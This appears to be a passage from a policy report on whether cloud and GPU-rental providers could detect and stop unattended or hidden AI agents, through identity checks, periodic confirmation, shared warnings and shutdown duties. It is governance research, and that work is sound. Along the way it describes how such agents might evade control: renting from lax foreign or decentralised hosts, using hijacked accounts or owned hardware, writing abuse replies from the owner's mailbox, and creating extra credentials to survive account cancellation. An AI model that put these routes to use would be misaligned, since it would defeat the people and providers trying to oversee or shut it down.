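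Those 120 GPUs would fill 15 eight-GPU servers, each with enough memory for a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter. The largest open-weight models would be harder to run. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits each, but eight H200s have only 1,128 gigabytes of memory. Eight of Nvidia's B300s would have enough, but in November 2026 Akash Network's *GPU Rental Pricing* listed them as available only on request, so a customer would have to deal with a person.

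Listed machines may also be unavailable. Nanos, Nishball and Patel describe in *Akash Network* how they tried to rent an H200, then an H100, then several gaming cards. They got none of these GPUs and were still waiting for bids hours later.

Vast.ai is much larger and advertises more than 20,000 GPUs. Few of the powerful ones were available on May 31, 2026, when *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) recorded 20 offers for A100s and ten for H100s. It also recorded 64 offers for each of three gaming cards, which looks more like a limit on search results than a full count.

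io.net's figures are the hardest to interpret. The company advertises more than 320,000 GPUs. Own Your Mind's *io.net* puts the registered total at 327,000 but says that only about 6,720 a day are verified as active, or roughly 2 percent. The anonymous review doesn't say where the smaller figure comes from, and elsewhere describes all 327,000 as verified.

There are good reasons to doubt the larger number. In 2024, io.net's founder said people had tried to connect about 1.8 million fake GPUs to earn rewards, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* reports that the company tested a reported half a million machines and verified 120,000, but people then questioned that figure too. Chainspot quotes a critic who found four different totals, from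 564,306 GPUs down to the 7,648 that a customer could try to rent.

Even a genuine GPU may be idle. io.net's public statistics showed only about 50 percent of its GPUs in use. The company told BeInCrypto that it needed spare machines for new customers (*Why Major Enterprises Are Choosing Decentralized Network Over AWS*).

The State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026) gives some idea of the size of conventional suppliers as of October 1, 2026. It has no totals for Amazon, Microsoft or Google, so the table uses two neoclouds instead.

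| Supply | Date | GPUs | In use | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akash | June 2026 | 249 | 119 | Everything from old gaming cards to H200s |
| Vast.ai | Undated | Over 20,000 | Not established | The company's own total |
| Vast.ai's cheaper machines | May 2026 | About 2,000 machines | 94% | An estimate made during a rush of cryptocurrency mining |
| io.net, registered | Undated | 327,000 | Not established | Idle and unverified machines |
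| io.net, verified daily | Undated | About 6,720 | Not established | A figure of unknown origin |
| Voltage Park | October 2026 | 24,000 | Not established | H100s only |
| CoreWeave, one cluster | October 2026 | 42,000 | Not established | H200s only |

Voltage Park alone has about 96 times as many GPUs as Akash had in June. But large customers may have reserved most of a neocloud's GPUs, so its total is a poor guide to how many a newcomer could rent.

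### Identity rules in other countries

Foreign cloud companies are a much bigger gap in identity checks than Akash. China and India require cloud companies to identify their customers, but the European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan have no such general requirement.

China's law against telecom and online fraud, in force since December 2022, requires server hosting and cloud businesses, among others, to obtain each customer's real identity. They must refuse anyone who won't give it, and check again if an account looks connected to fraud. Foreigners who rent servers in mainland China have to register too. The law has no general exemption for small sellers, and renting out servers commercially also requires a telecommunications licence, so a person with a spare gaming card could not legally rent it out without getting a licence and checking customers' identities.

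India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued similar rules in 2022. Data centres, cloud companies and sellers of virtual servers must record each customer's validated name, address and phone number, their reason for renting and, for corporate customers, who owns the company. They must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves. The rules also cover foreign customers. Small companies received extra time to comply, but no exemption.

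The EU regulates cloud companies mainly for security. The NIS2 Directive requires them to protect their systems and report serious incidents, but it requires verification of customer details only for domain names. The Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces to check the identity of businesses that sell to consumers, though small marketplaces are exempt. A larger GPU marketplace might therefore have to identify some of its hosts, but not its renters. Since August 2026, prosecutors in one EU country have been able to order a provider in another to hand over customer data, but only data the provider already has.

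The United Kingdom also has security rules for cloud companies, with an exemption for the smallest, but no general duty to verify who rents a server. Japan's law against money laundering requires identity checks by banks and some other businesses that criminals use to hide, such as mail-receiving and call-forwarding services, but it does not list cloud companies.

| Place | Must cloud companies verify renters? | Foreign customers | Small sellers |
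|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | Covered when they rent in mainland China | Covered, and need a licence |
| India | Yes | Covered | Covered |
| European Union | No EU-wide duty | No separate rule | Exempt from some related duties |
| United Kingdom | No general duty | No separate rule | The smallest are exempt from security rules |
| Japan | No general duty | No separate rule | No separate rule |

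Countries that don't require identity checks have plenty of GPUs. State of AI Report lists about 4,000 Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and more than 4,000 B200s at the Japanese company SoftBank, over 30 times Akash's total in June. It also lists a site in Portugal with more than 12,600 newer chips, but Microsoft rents that capacity, so national totals can be misleading. India has a strict rule but also a large supply. The cloud company Yotta alone operates 8,192 H100s there.

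Many foreign companies check customers for their own reasons, as American ones do, but because the law doesn't require these checks, a foreign company can relax them to win business.

### Computing that involves no new customer

**Resold capacity.** A provider may have verified the company that rents its machines but know nothing about the people that company sublets them to. In *The Great GPU Shortage*, SemiAnalysis says it heard in early 2026 of renters dividing up their clusters and subletting the parts. Nobody seems to have published a count. The proposed US rule would cover American resellers, but a start-up that sublets a few spare GPUs might not realize that this makes it a reseller.

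**Hijacked accounts.** An intruder who takes over an existing account uses the real customer's name, credit and quota. In January 2024, Ukrainian police arrested a man they accused of breaking into 1,500 accounts belonging to a subsidiary of a large online retailer and creating more than a million virtual servers to mine cryptocurrency. Europol, the EU's police agency, put the proceeds at about $2 million.

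Cryptocurrency mining is a common use of stolen cloud computing. Google reported in November 2021 that it had found mining on 86 percent of 50 recently compromised customer machines it examined. Mining uses a lot of computing, and the real customer gets the bill, so the customer usually has a reason to investigate. An agent that ran one small model on a large company's account would add less to the bill and might go unnoticed for longer.

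The customer can also leave the door open, as Modal's customer did in the Hugging Face incident.

An agent could turn to computers infected with malware, but few of them could run a capable model. In May 2024, the US Justice Department announced that it had dismantled 911 S5, a network of infected computers linked to more than 19 million internet addresses. That figure may overstate the number of computers, because one computer can have many addresses over time. The network's operator sold access to the computers' internet connections, which doesn't require a GPU.

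An agent would have to find which infected machines have good graphics cards, or run very small models on the rest. Models that small could not yet spread by themselves in Zhou and Freeman's tests.

An operator who owns a suitable computer doesn't need to rent one, and older data-centre chips have become cheap. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes running a 70-billion-parameter model on second-hand GPUs. It reports that the price of Nvidia's V100 fell from about $215 to $50–60 in two years as data centres replaced working equipment.

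The smaller version of the V100 has 16 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them have 128, enough for a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits. They would cost at most $480. One H100 can hold the same model, but renting it on Akash at November's average price of $2.73 an hour would cost that much in just over a week. The buyer also needs a server to put the cards in. At 300 watts each, the cards would use

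8 × 0.3 kW × 24 hours = 57.6 kWh

of electricity a day, or about $9 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The savings would be obvious to an operator who wanted to hide and had somewhere to put a noisy machine. An agent with no operator would still need someone to set the machine up.

Many suitable GPUs are already in private hands. Basu studied Pearl, a blockchain that rewards people for doing the kind of arithmetic AI models use, and estimated that its miners had the equivalent of about 320,000 GPUs. Basu examined 8,012 of the machines and concluded from their speed that all of them could run some AI model. About a quarter looked like the weakest gaming cards, and fewer than 4 percent looked like H100s or better. Some of the machines were rented, so the miners do not own all of them.

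Rental rules can't cover computers that people own. This is one reason *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a global registry of chips and a record of who has held each one, as well as identity checks. The proposal is meant to stop dangerously large training runs, and tracking every old graphics card in people's homes would be a much bigger task.

### Would agents simply move to the weakest supplier?

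People who expect identity checks to fail argue that an agent needs only one supplier that doesn't require them. An agent can compare offers automatically, it needs no fast connection to other agents, and an obscure host's GPU runs the model as well as Amazon's. Stricter American rules would then take business from American companies without stopping the agent.

This argument is convincing for a single agent. On June 23, Akash had 130 idle GPUs, and a modest agent needs one. But at one each, those GPUs could support at most 130 more agents, and fewer if the agents needed the larger models. For each $100 million a year, METR's agents could afford 8,600 H100s, about 35 times the number of GPUs on the whole Akash network. To grow that large, the agent population would need foreign cloud companies, its own hardware, stolen computing or a much bigger Akash.

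The public release of Pearl's mining software in May 2026 is a useful test of what happens when many automated buyers arrive at once. Afterward, the share of Vast.ai's cheaper machines in use rose from about 57 to 94 percent, and prices rose by 38 percent in two weeks. This implies that the number of idle machines fell from about 860 to 120, out of roughly 2,000.

Mining did not cause all of the price rise. As a comparison, Basu used data-centre GPUs, which miners rented less. Prices for those GPUs rose by 15 percent over the same period, which leaves 23 percentage points for mining if both groups would otherwise have moved together. Many agents seeking the same small machines could raise prices in the same way, and each additional agent would make it harder for the others to cover their costs.

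Agents would also have to outbid other buyers. At June prices, mining Pearl on an RTX 4090 earned about 67 cents an hour, so a miner could pay almost that much per hour to rent one. The agent samiopenlife earned less than three cents an hour over its 79 days. Agents that earned far more, for example through fraud, could outbid the miners.

Higher prices might draw out more supply for the agents. Miners could rent out their cards instead of mining, and Akash has opened its network to owners of gaming PCs. But Akash's recent history gives some reason to doubt this. Akash Network's *PIP Spot and Reservation Revenue Share Proposal* (2026) describes a "supply-constrained market" and reports that use of Akash's subsidized GPUs rose from about 59 percent in February 2026 to 72 percent in May. Yet the network as a whole had far fewer GPUs than the year before, so strong demand had not attracted enough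 GPUs to replace those that left.

Conventional suppliers had little need to compete for anonymous customers in the first half of 2026. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had sold out completely. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* describes a few neoclouds that still offered one-year rentals, though some of these companies wanted full payment in advance. The market may have eased since then, because the November export rule has led Asian data centres to look for new customers.

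Scarcity also affects how long an agent can keep running. Suppose that each rental lasts L days on average, and that whenever one ends, the agent has a chance s of finding another before it has to stop. Its expected total running time is

L ÷ (1 − s)

If an agent rents computing for 30 days at a time and has a 90 percent chance of moving successfully at the end of each rental, it lasts 300 days on average. If identity checks and shortages reduce that chance to 50 percent, the average falls to 60 days. An attentive owner can repair a failed move by hand, so the difference matters most for an agent without anyone to help it.

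Rentals on Akash are usually short. In the first quarter of 2026, renters began 43,540 leases, and an average of 583 were active at any time, according to TokenPost. Dividing the number of active leases by the number that begin each day gives their average length:

583 ÷ (43,540 ÷ 90) ≈ 1.2 days

This suggests that few customers were using the network for the long, steady rentals an unattended agent would need. It doesn't show that hosts are unreliable, since renters may have wanted only a day of computing.

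An agent can handle the mechanics of replacing a rented machine without help, at least in a demonstration. *Q1 2026 Report* (Javed, 2026) describes AkashGuard, a programming contest entry that checks a group of services every 30 seconds. If it is at least moderately sure that one has failed, it closes the rental, accepts another host's bid and waits for the replacement to start. AkashGuard relied on an AI model that ran elsewhere and an account that its makers had set up, so it didn't have to rescue itself or pass an identity check.

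Cryptocurrency exchanges offer some evidence from outside computing, because for years customers could choose whether to use one that checked identity. Until August 2021, Binance, the largest exchange, let people trade with little more than an email address if they kept withdrawals below a limit. It then began requiring identity documents and remained the largest. Most of its customers evidently preferred showing a document to moving to a smaller competitor.

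*The Impact of Cryptocurrency Regulation on Trading Markets* (2021), a broader comparison by the legal scholars Feinstein and Werbach, examined trading around regulatory announcements in many countries. It found almost no systematic effect, including from measures against money laundering. This is evidence against one of Voci's objections to the US proposal, that stricter rules would drive away a large share of ordinary business.

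Neither example shows what the few customers with something to hide did, and those customers are the ones who resemble a hidden operator. Traders also have a reason to stay on a large exchange that doesn't apply to people renting computing. A large exchange has more buyers and sellers, so traders would get worse prices on a small one, but a rented GPU does the same work however many customers its owner has.

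## What could providers do beyond checking identity, and at what cost?

Providers could regularly ask customers whether they still want a rental, warn each other about customers they have cut off, and stop an agent when someone reports it. Asking regularly, in a way that only the owner can answer, would be the most effective of these against abandoned agents, and it wouldn't require a passport. Monitoring alone would not find abandoned agents, since a provider's records don't show whether anyone is supervising an agent.

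### What a provider can see

Providers collect a lot of information to bill customers and keep machines working. Heim and colleagues examined how easily customers could disguise it, drawing partly on interviews with six commercial providers.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, card, internet addresses, login times | Yes | Much of it |
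| Number and type of machines, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, but the work would probably run slower |
| How busy each GPU and its memory are | At some providers | Partly, but the work would probably run slower |
| The customer's code and data | Normally no | Does not arise |

Many providers also measure how much data enters and leaves their machines. Code and data would reveal the most about an agent, but Heim and colleagues consider it unacceptable for providers to access them directly.

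Login times may be the best clue that nobody is supervising an agent. If an access key is still being used to rent machines but its owner has not signed in to the provider's website for six months, the owner may have forgotten about the agent. But many ordinary servers that have run for years without trouble show the same pattern, and an owner can supervise an agent closely without ever visiting the website.

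### Can a provider recognise an unattended agent?

Most research on recognising workloads is about detecting whether a customer is training a model or only running one. In 2024, Heim and colleagues cited software that was 95 percent accurate at telling different kinds of AI work apart. They warned that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

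*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes software that detects training from nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari took these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. The software separated training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy and mistook other work for training about 3 percent of the time. Training is hard to disguise because its extra calculations use more energy.

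An agent normally only runs a model, so this software would put it in the same category as a chatbot. Other recent methods wouldn't identify an unattended agent either. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses five-second readings of the electric current a GPU draws to check whether customers are doing the work they declared. An owner could truthfully declare that a machine was running a language model, and the declaration would still be true after the owner had forgotten about the machine. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for one dominant training run in the power use of a whole data centre, where a single agent would be far too small to notice.

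Agents use models differently from people. According to *AgentPerfBench* (2026), programming agents read about 355 tokens for each one they write, while the ratio for chat is in single digits. The token counts are in the customer's software, but the difference also affects the hardware. With one 20-billion-parameter model, a programming agent waited 2.2 seconds for the first token of an answer, compared with 0.27 seconds for a chat user.

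Caching changes this pattern. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) found that a system that saves its earlier calculations can reuse most of what the agent has already read, so it spends most of its time writing. Two agents doing similar work could therefore look quite different to a provider if only one uses caching.

Agents also pause while they wait for other programs. *SAGA* (2026) puts these pauses at 50 milliseconds to more than 30 seconds, and describes agents as rapidly becoming a dominant use of GPU clusters. A provider that flagged every customer with such pauses would flag many of its ordinary customers.

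Network traffic reveals somewhat more. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a method that identifies which agent produced a stream of encrypted traffic, with an F1 score of 0.866. F1 combines the share of cases a method finds with the share of its answers that are right, and a perfect score is 1. But if an agent and its model run on the same rented machine, the messages between them never cross the provider's network, so the provider sees only the agent's traffic with other machines.

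None of these methods tries to detect whether a person is watching. Even a good detector would produce mostly false alarms, because abandoned agents are probably rare. Suppose that 10 of a provider's 10,000 customers have abandoned an agent, and that a detector finds nearly all of them but wrongly flags 3.06 percent of everyone else, the error rate in Rahman and Tajdari's training test. The number of false alarms would be

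9,990 × 0.0306 ≈ 306

Only about 3 percent of the flagged customers would really have abandoned an agent. A rate that low might justify sending every flagged customer a polite message, but not switching off their machines.

### Repeating the identity check

A provider could repeat the identity check every year, or whenever a customer changes something important such as the payment card. The customer would show a document again, or show their face live so the provider could compare it with the picture on file. The 2024 US proposal would require periodic checks on foreign customers' information but sets no interval. From July 2027, banks in the European Union must update customers' information at least every five years, and every year for high-risk customers.

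This measure works best against an agent that has no operator left, because nobody is there to show a face. It also hinders an operator using a borrowed identity, because the person who lent it has to take part again and may refuse or ask for more money.

An identified owner would easily pass a repeat identity check, even if they had not looked at the agent since the previous one. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* calls for continuing monitoring because an agent may change its tools or model after approval, but checking the owner's passport again would not reveal such changes.

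### Warning other providers

Companies normally keep their usage records to themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a customer refused by one provider can spread the work across several others. Under a warning scheme, a provider that closed an account for serious abuse would send other providers an identifier for the customer, with the reason for the closure and its date. Those providers could then question the customer before renting out a machine.

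Cloud companies already exchange some information with other businesses to prevent fraud, according to Heim and colleagues. US banks go further under a 2001 law that lets them tell each other about suspected money laundering and protects them from lawsuits for doing so.

Sharing a hash of a passport number instead of the number itself would, on its own, protect customers' privacy only weakly. A nine-digit number has only a billion possible values, and a modern GPU can hash all of them in about a second and look for a match. Providers would need to add a secret key to the calculation or have a trusted organisation compare the records for them.

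Warnings between providers would be most useful against a hidden operator who used the same identity or card at several companies. They could also slow the growth of the agent population in METR's scenario if many copies shared a source of money. They would not help with an agent that had lost its operator but harmed nobody, because no provider would have a reason to send one. They would also fail to catch an operator who used a new identity.

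False warnings are a serious danger. If a thief used someone's passport to open an account, every provider might refuse the victim, who wouldn't know why. A fair scheme would need evidence and an expiry date for each warning, and a way to appeal.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, does not disclose customer information to people who report abuse, according to its *Abuse reporting FAQs*. This protects customers from harassment and from false complaints made to discover their names, but it also prevents victims of an attack from telling other providers whom to look out for.

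### Requiring a person who answers

Amazon already requires customers who receive an abuse notice to explain what they have done to prevent the problem from happening again. AWS warns that it might block the customer's resources or suspend the account if it gets no reply within 24 hours. Customers can ask for more time, but AWS's *Abuse notice FAQs* describe this as exceptional. Companies that register domain names have a similar but slower process. Their contracts with ICANN, which coordinates internet names, let them suspend a name if its owner ignores questions about contact details for 15 days.

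Amazon's procedure would miss many unattended agents, because it begins with a complaint and accepts a reply by email. An agent with access to its owner's mailbox could write a convincing explanation itself. To reach a person, a provider would have to ask for confirmation on a regular schedule and require a response that the agent couldn't give, such as one made on a phone that the owner unlocks with a fingerprint. It could also ask the owner to approve the next period's spending, so that the owner would at least see the bill.

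The interval between questions is a compromise. If the provider asks every T days and allows g days for an answer, an abandoned agent keeps running for an average of

T ÷ 2 + g

days. But responsible owners sometimes miss messages too. If an owner misses each one with probability q, independently of the others, and receives n of them a year, the chance of at least one mistaken shutdown during the year is

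1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The table assumes that owners have three days to answer and miss 2 percent of the questions. The 2 percent is only an illustration.

| Provider asks | Average time an abandoned agent keeps running | Owner's chance of a mistaken shutdown in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 6.5 days | 65% |
| Every month | 18 days | 22% |
| Every three months | 49 days | 8% |
| Every year | 186 days | 2% |

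Asking the customer a question every three months seems reasonable for a machine that runs continuously. Reminders and a second contact would reduce mistakes. A customer who rents a GPU for an afternoon wouldn't need to be asked at all.

Requiring customers to confirm periodically that somebody is still in charge of a server catches agents with no operator, as well as those whose identified owners have stopped reading their messages. It does little about an operator who is hiding, because that person can answer without giving a real name. This also makes the measure attractive for privacy, since a dissident who rents a server anonymously could confirm every three months and remain anonymous.

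### Stopping a rental on notice

The law could also require providers to stop a workload soon after they receive a valid notice. This is technically easy if the notice identifies the account, since providers routinely cut off accounts. Stopping a particular model wherever it runs is much harder, and Heim and colleagues thought providers couldn't do it without looking at customers' code or data.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) explains that a shutdown can range from disconnecting one chip to a whole data centre, and that different people may control each option. Whoever gives the order therefore has to find out where the incident is coming from, which action would stop it with the least disruption, and whom to contact. The internet address used in an attack may lead quickly to the provider of a rented machine, but on Akash it may lead to the host's home.

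The duty could reach agents in all three situations, because the provider would not have to know who the operator was or wait for a reply. But someone would first have to notice the agent and report it, so an agent that paid its rent and caused no complaints would keep running.

The law does not yet provide a quick way to force a shutdown. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that US officials could not lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped AI system at short notice. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues also note that the places that could host an escaped agent are smaller, more numerous and harder to find than those that train models.

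The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order an AI company to shut down a dangerous system. It applies to companies that run a system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, offer it to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A business that only rents out GPUs does not meet this definition, and neither does a person who runs an open-weight model on a rented GPU. The Secretary would have to update the definitions every year, so what the law covers could change.

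The bill's procedure could still be a model for rental companies. Under the bill, a company could ask the Secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours but would have to obey it in the meantime. It would also have to keep the model's weights and operating records, and tell users about the order where practicable. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day. If a GPU provider likewise saved a copy of the customer's disk before stopping the machine, investigators would keep their evidence and a wrongly accused customer could resume work.

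A duty that anyone could trigger with a complaint would be much easier to abuse than one that only a court or government agency could trigger. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that it remains dangerously unclear who should be able to order a shutdown, what it should cover and when it is justified. For less certain cases, Heim and colleagues suggest milder steps, such as reducing a customer's computing power during an investigation.

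### What would honest customers pay?

Repeating identity checks would put customers' privacy at greater risk, because providers would have a reason to store faces and documents for longer, and stored images attract thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents through a contractor that handled customer support. A provider could reduce the risk by keeping only the result of each check, but then it would have no earlier picture to compare with a new one.

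A provider that monitored its customers to find unattended agents would also collect potentially sensitive information about everyone else. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes how an eavesdropper could use encrypted traffic to recognise which agents someone uses and then infer sensitive facts about that person. Governments may also want the information providers collect. Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022 the US government used foreign surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts.

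Some people who worry about dangerous AI want such records because investigators could use them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that providers log all use of their computers under the customer's verified identity, and that regulators inspect the logs. The logs could help trace an agent after it had done harm. Logging small rentals seems excessive, since it would record what every student and start-up did.

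**Exclusion.** A repeated check could shut out people whose documents have expired, as well as those who never had any. Technical errors add up too. If about 92 percent of genuine customers pass a document and face check at the first attempt, and the errors are independent, the share who pass five yearly checks in a row without a retry is

0.92⁵ ≈ 66%

In practice the same people would probably fail repeatedly, for instance because a product handles their type of document badly. Fewer people would then be affected in total, but their exclusion would last longer. Providers would need to offer another way to pass, such as a video call with an employee.

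Someone who rents out a gaming computer from home can't be available to answer complaints day and night. Vast.ai could receive the complaints, question the renter and tell the host what to do. Akash may have no company to do this. But a host there can close a lease without knowing who the renter is, so it could more easily obey a duty to cut off a renter than a duty to identify one. Authorities would still have to find the host and give it enough time to respond.

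Companies such as Levangie Labs want their agents to add servers without waiting for a person. Providers would prevent this if they required approval for every rental, but asking one question about the whole account every three months would hardly affect these companies. A company could name a department as its contact, so that its business wouldn't be shut down because one employee was on holiday.

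Mistaken shutdowns are a larger worry for these customers. In comments below Amazon's instructions, one complained that false spam reports had interrupted business, and another described months of generic replies that resolved nothing. As shutdown powers become more common, companies that depend on somebody else's agent also face this risk. In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) advises organisations to plan how to keep working if an AI system suddenly stops.

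### An owner who stops paying attention

Suppose an American opens a GPU account on January 1 and passes a thorough identity check. The owner's agent runs a small model on one machine at $0.43 an hour and pays with a saved card. The owner last looks at it on March 1, when the card is valid for another 30 months, long enough for the agent to spend about $9,400.

The result depends on whether the owner has stopped responding or still approves whatever appears on their phone. The table assumes the owner has 14 days to complete an identity check and three days to answer a routine question. In the two rows with a complaint, the agent starts sending spam and someone reports it on June 1.

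| Measure | Owner no longer responds | Owner responds without looking at the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check at sign-up only | Runs until the card fails | Runs until the card fails |
| New identity check every January 1 | Stops January 15, after 320 days | Keeps running |
| Warnings shared between providers | Keeps running | Keeps running |
| Question every three months | Stops April 4, after 34 days | Keeps running |
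| Complaint, with 24 hours for the owner to answer | Stops June 2, after 93 days | Keeps running if the provider accepts the answer |
| Complaint, with a duty to stop the machine within 24 hours | Stops June 2, after 93 days | Stops June 2, after 93 days |

The three-monthly question works fastest and costs the owner about $350 in unwanted rent, compared with about $3,300 for the yearly identity check. The question fails if the owner approves the spending out of habit. Only the duty to stop works in both cases, but if the agent sent no spam, nobody would complain and the duty would never apply.

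In this example, shared warnings could help only after a provider has closed the account, by alerting the next company if the agent tried to open a new one with the same card. The agent might not need a new account, though, if it already had access to another. Colgan and colleagues imagine an agent that creates extra credentials under its operator's verified billing relationship, so that nobody has a complete list of them. Cancelling only the key named in the complaint could leave such an agent running, so the provider would have to suspend the whole account.
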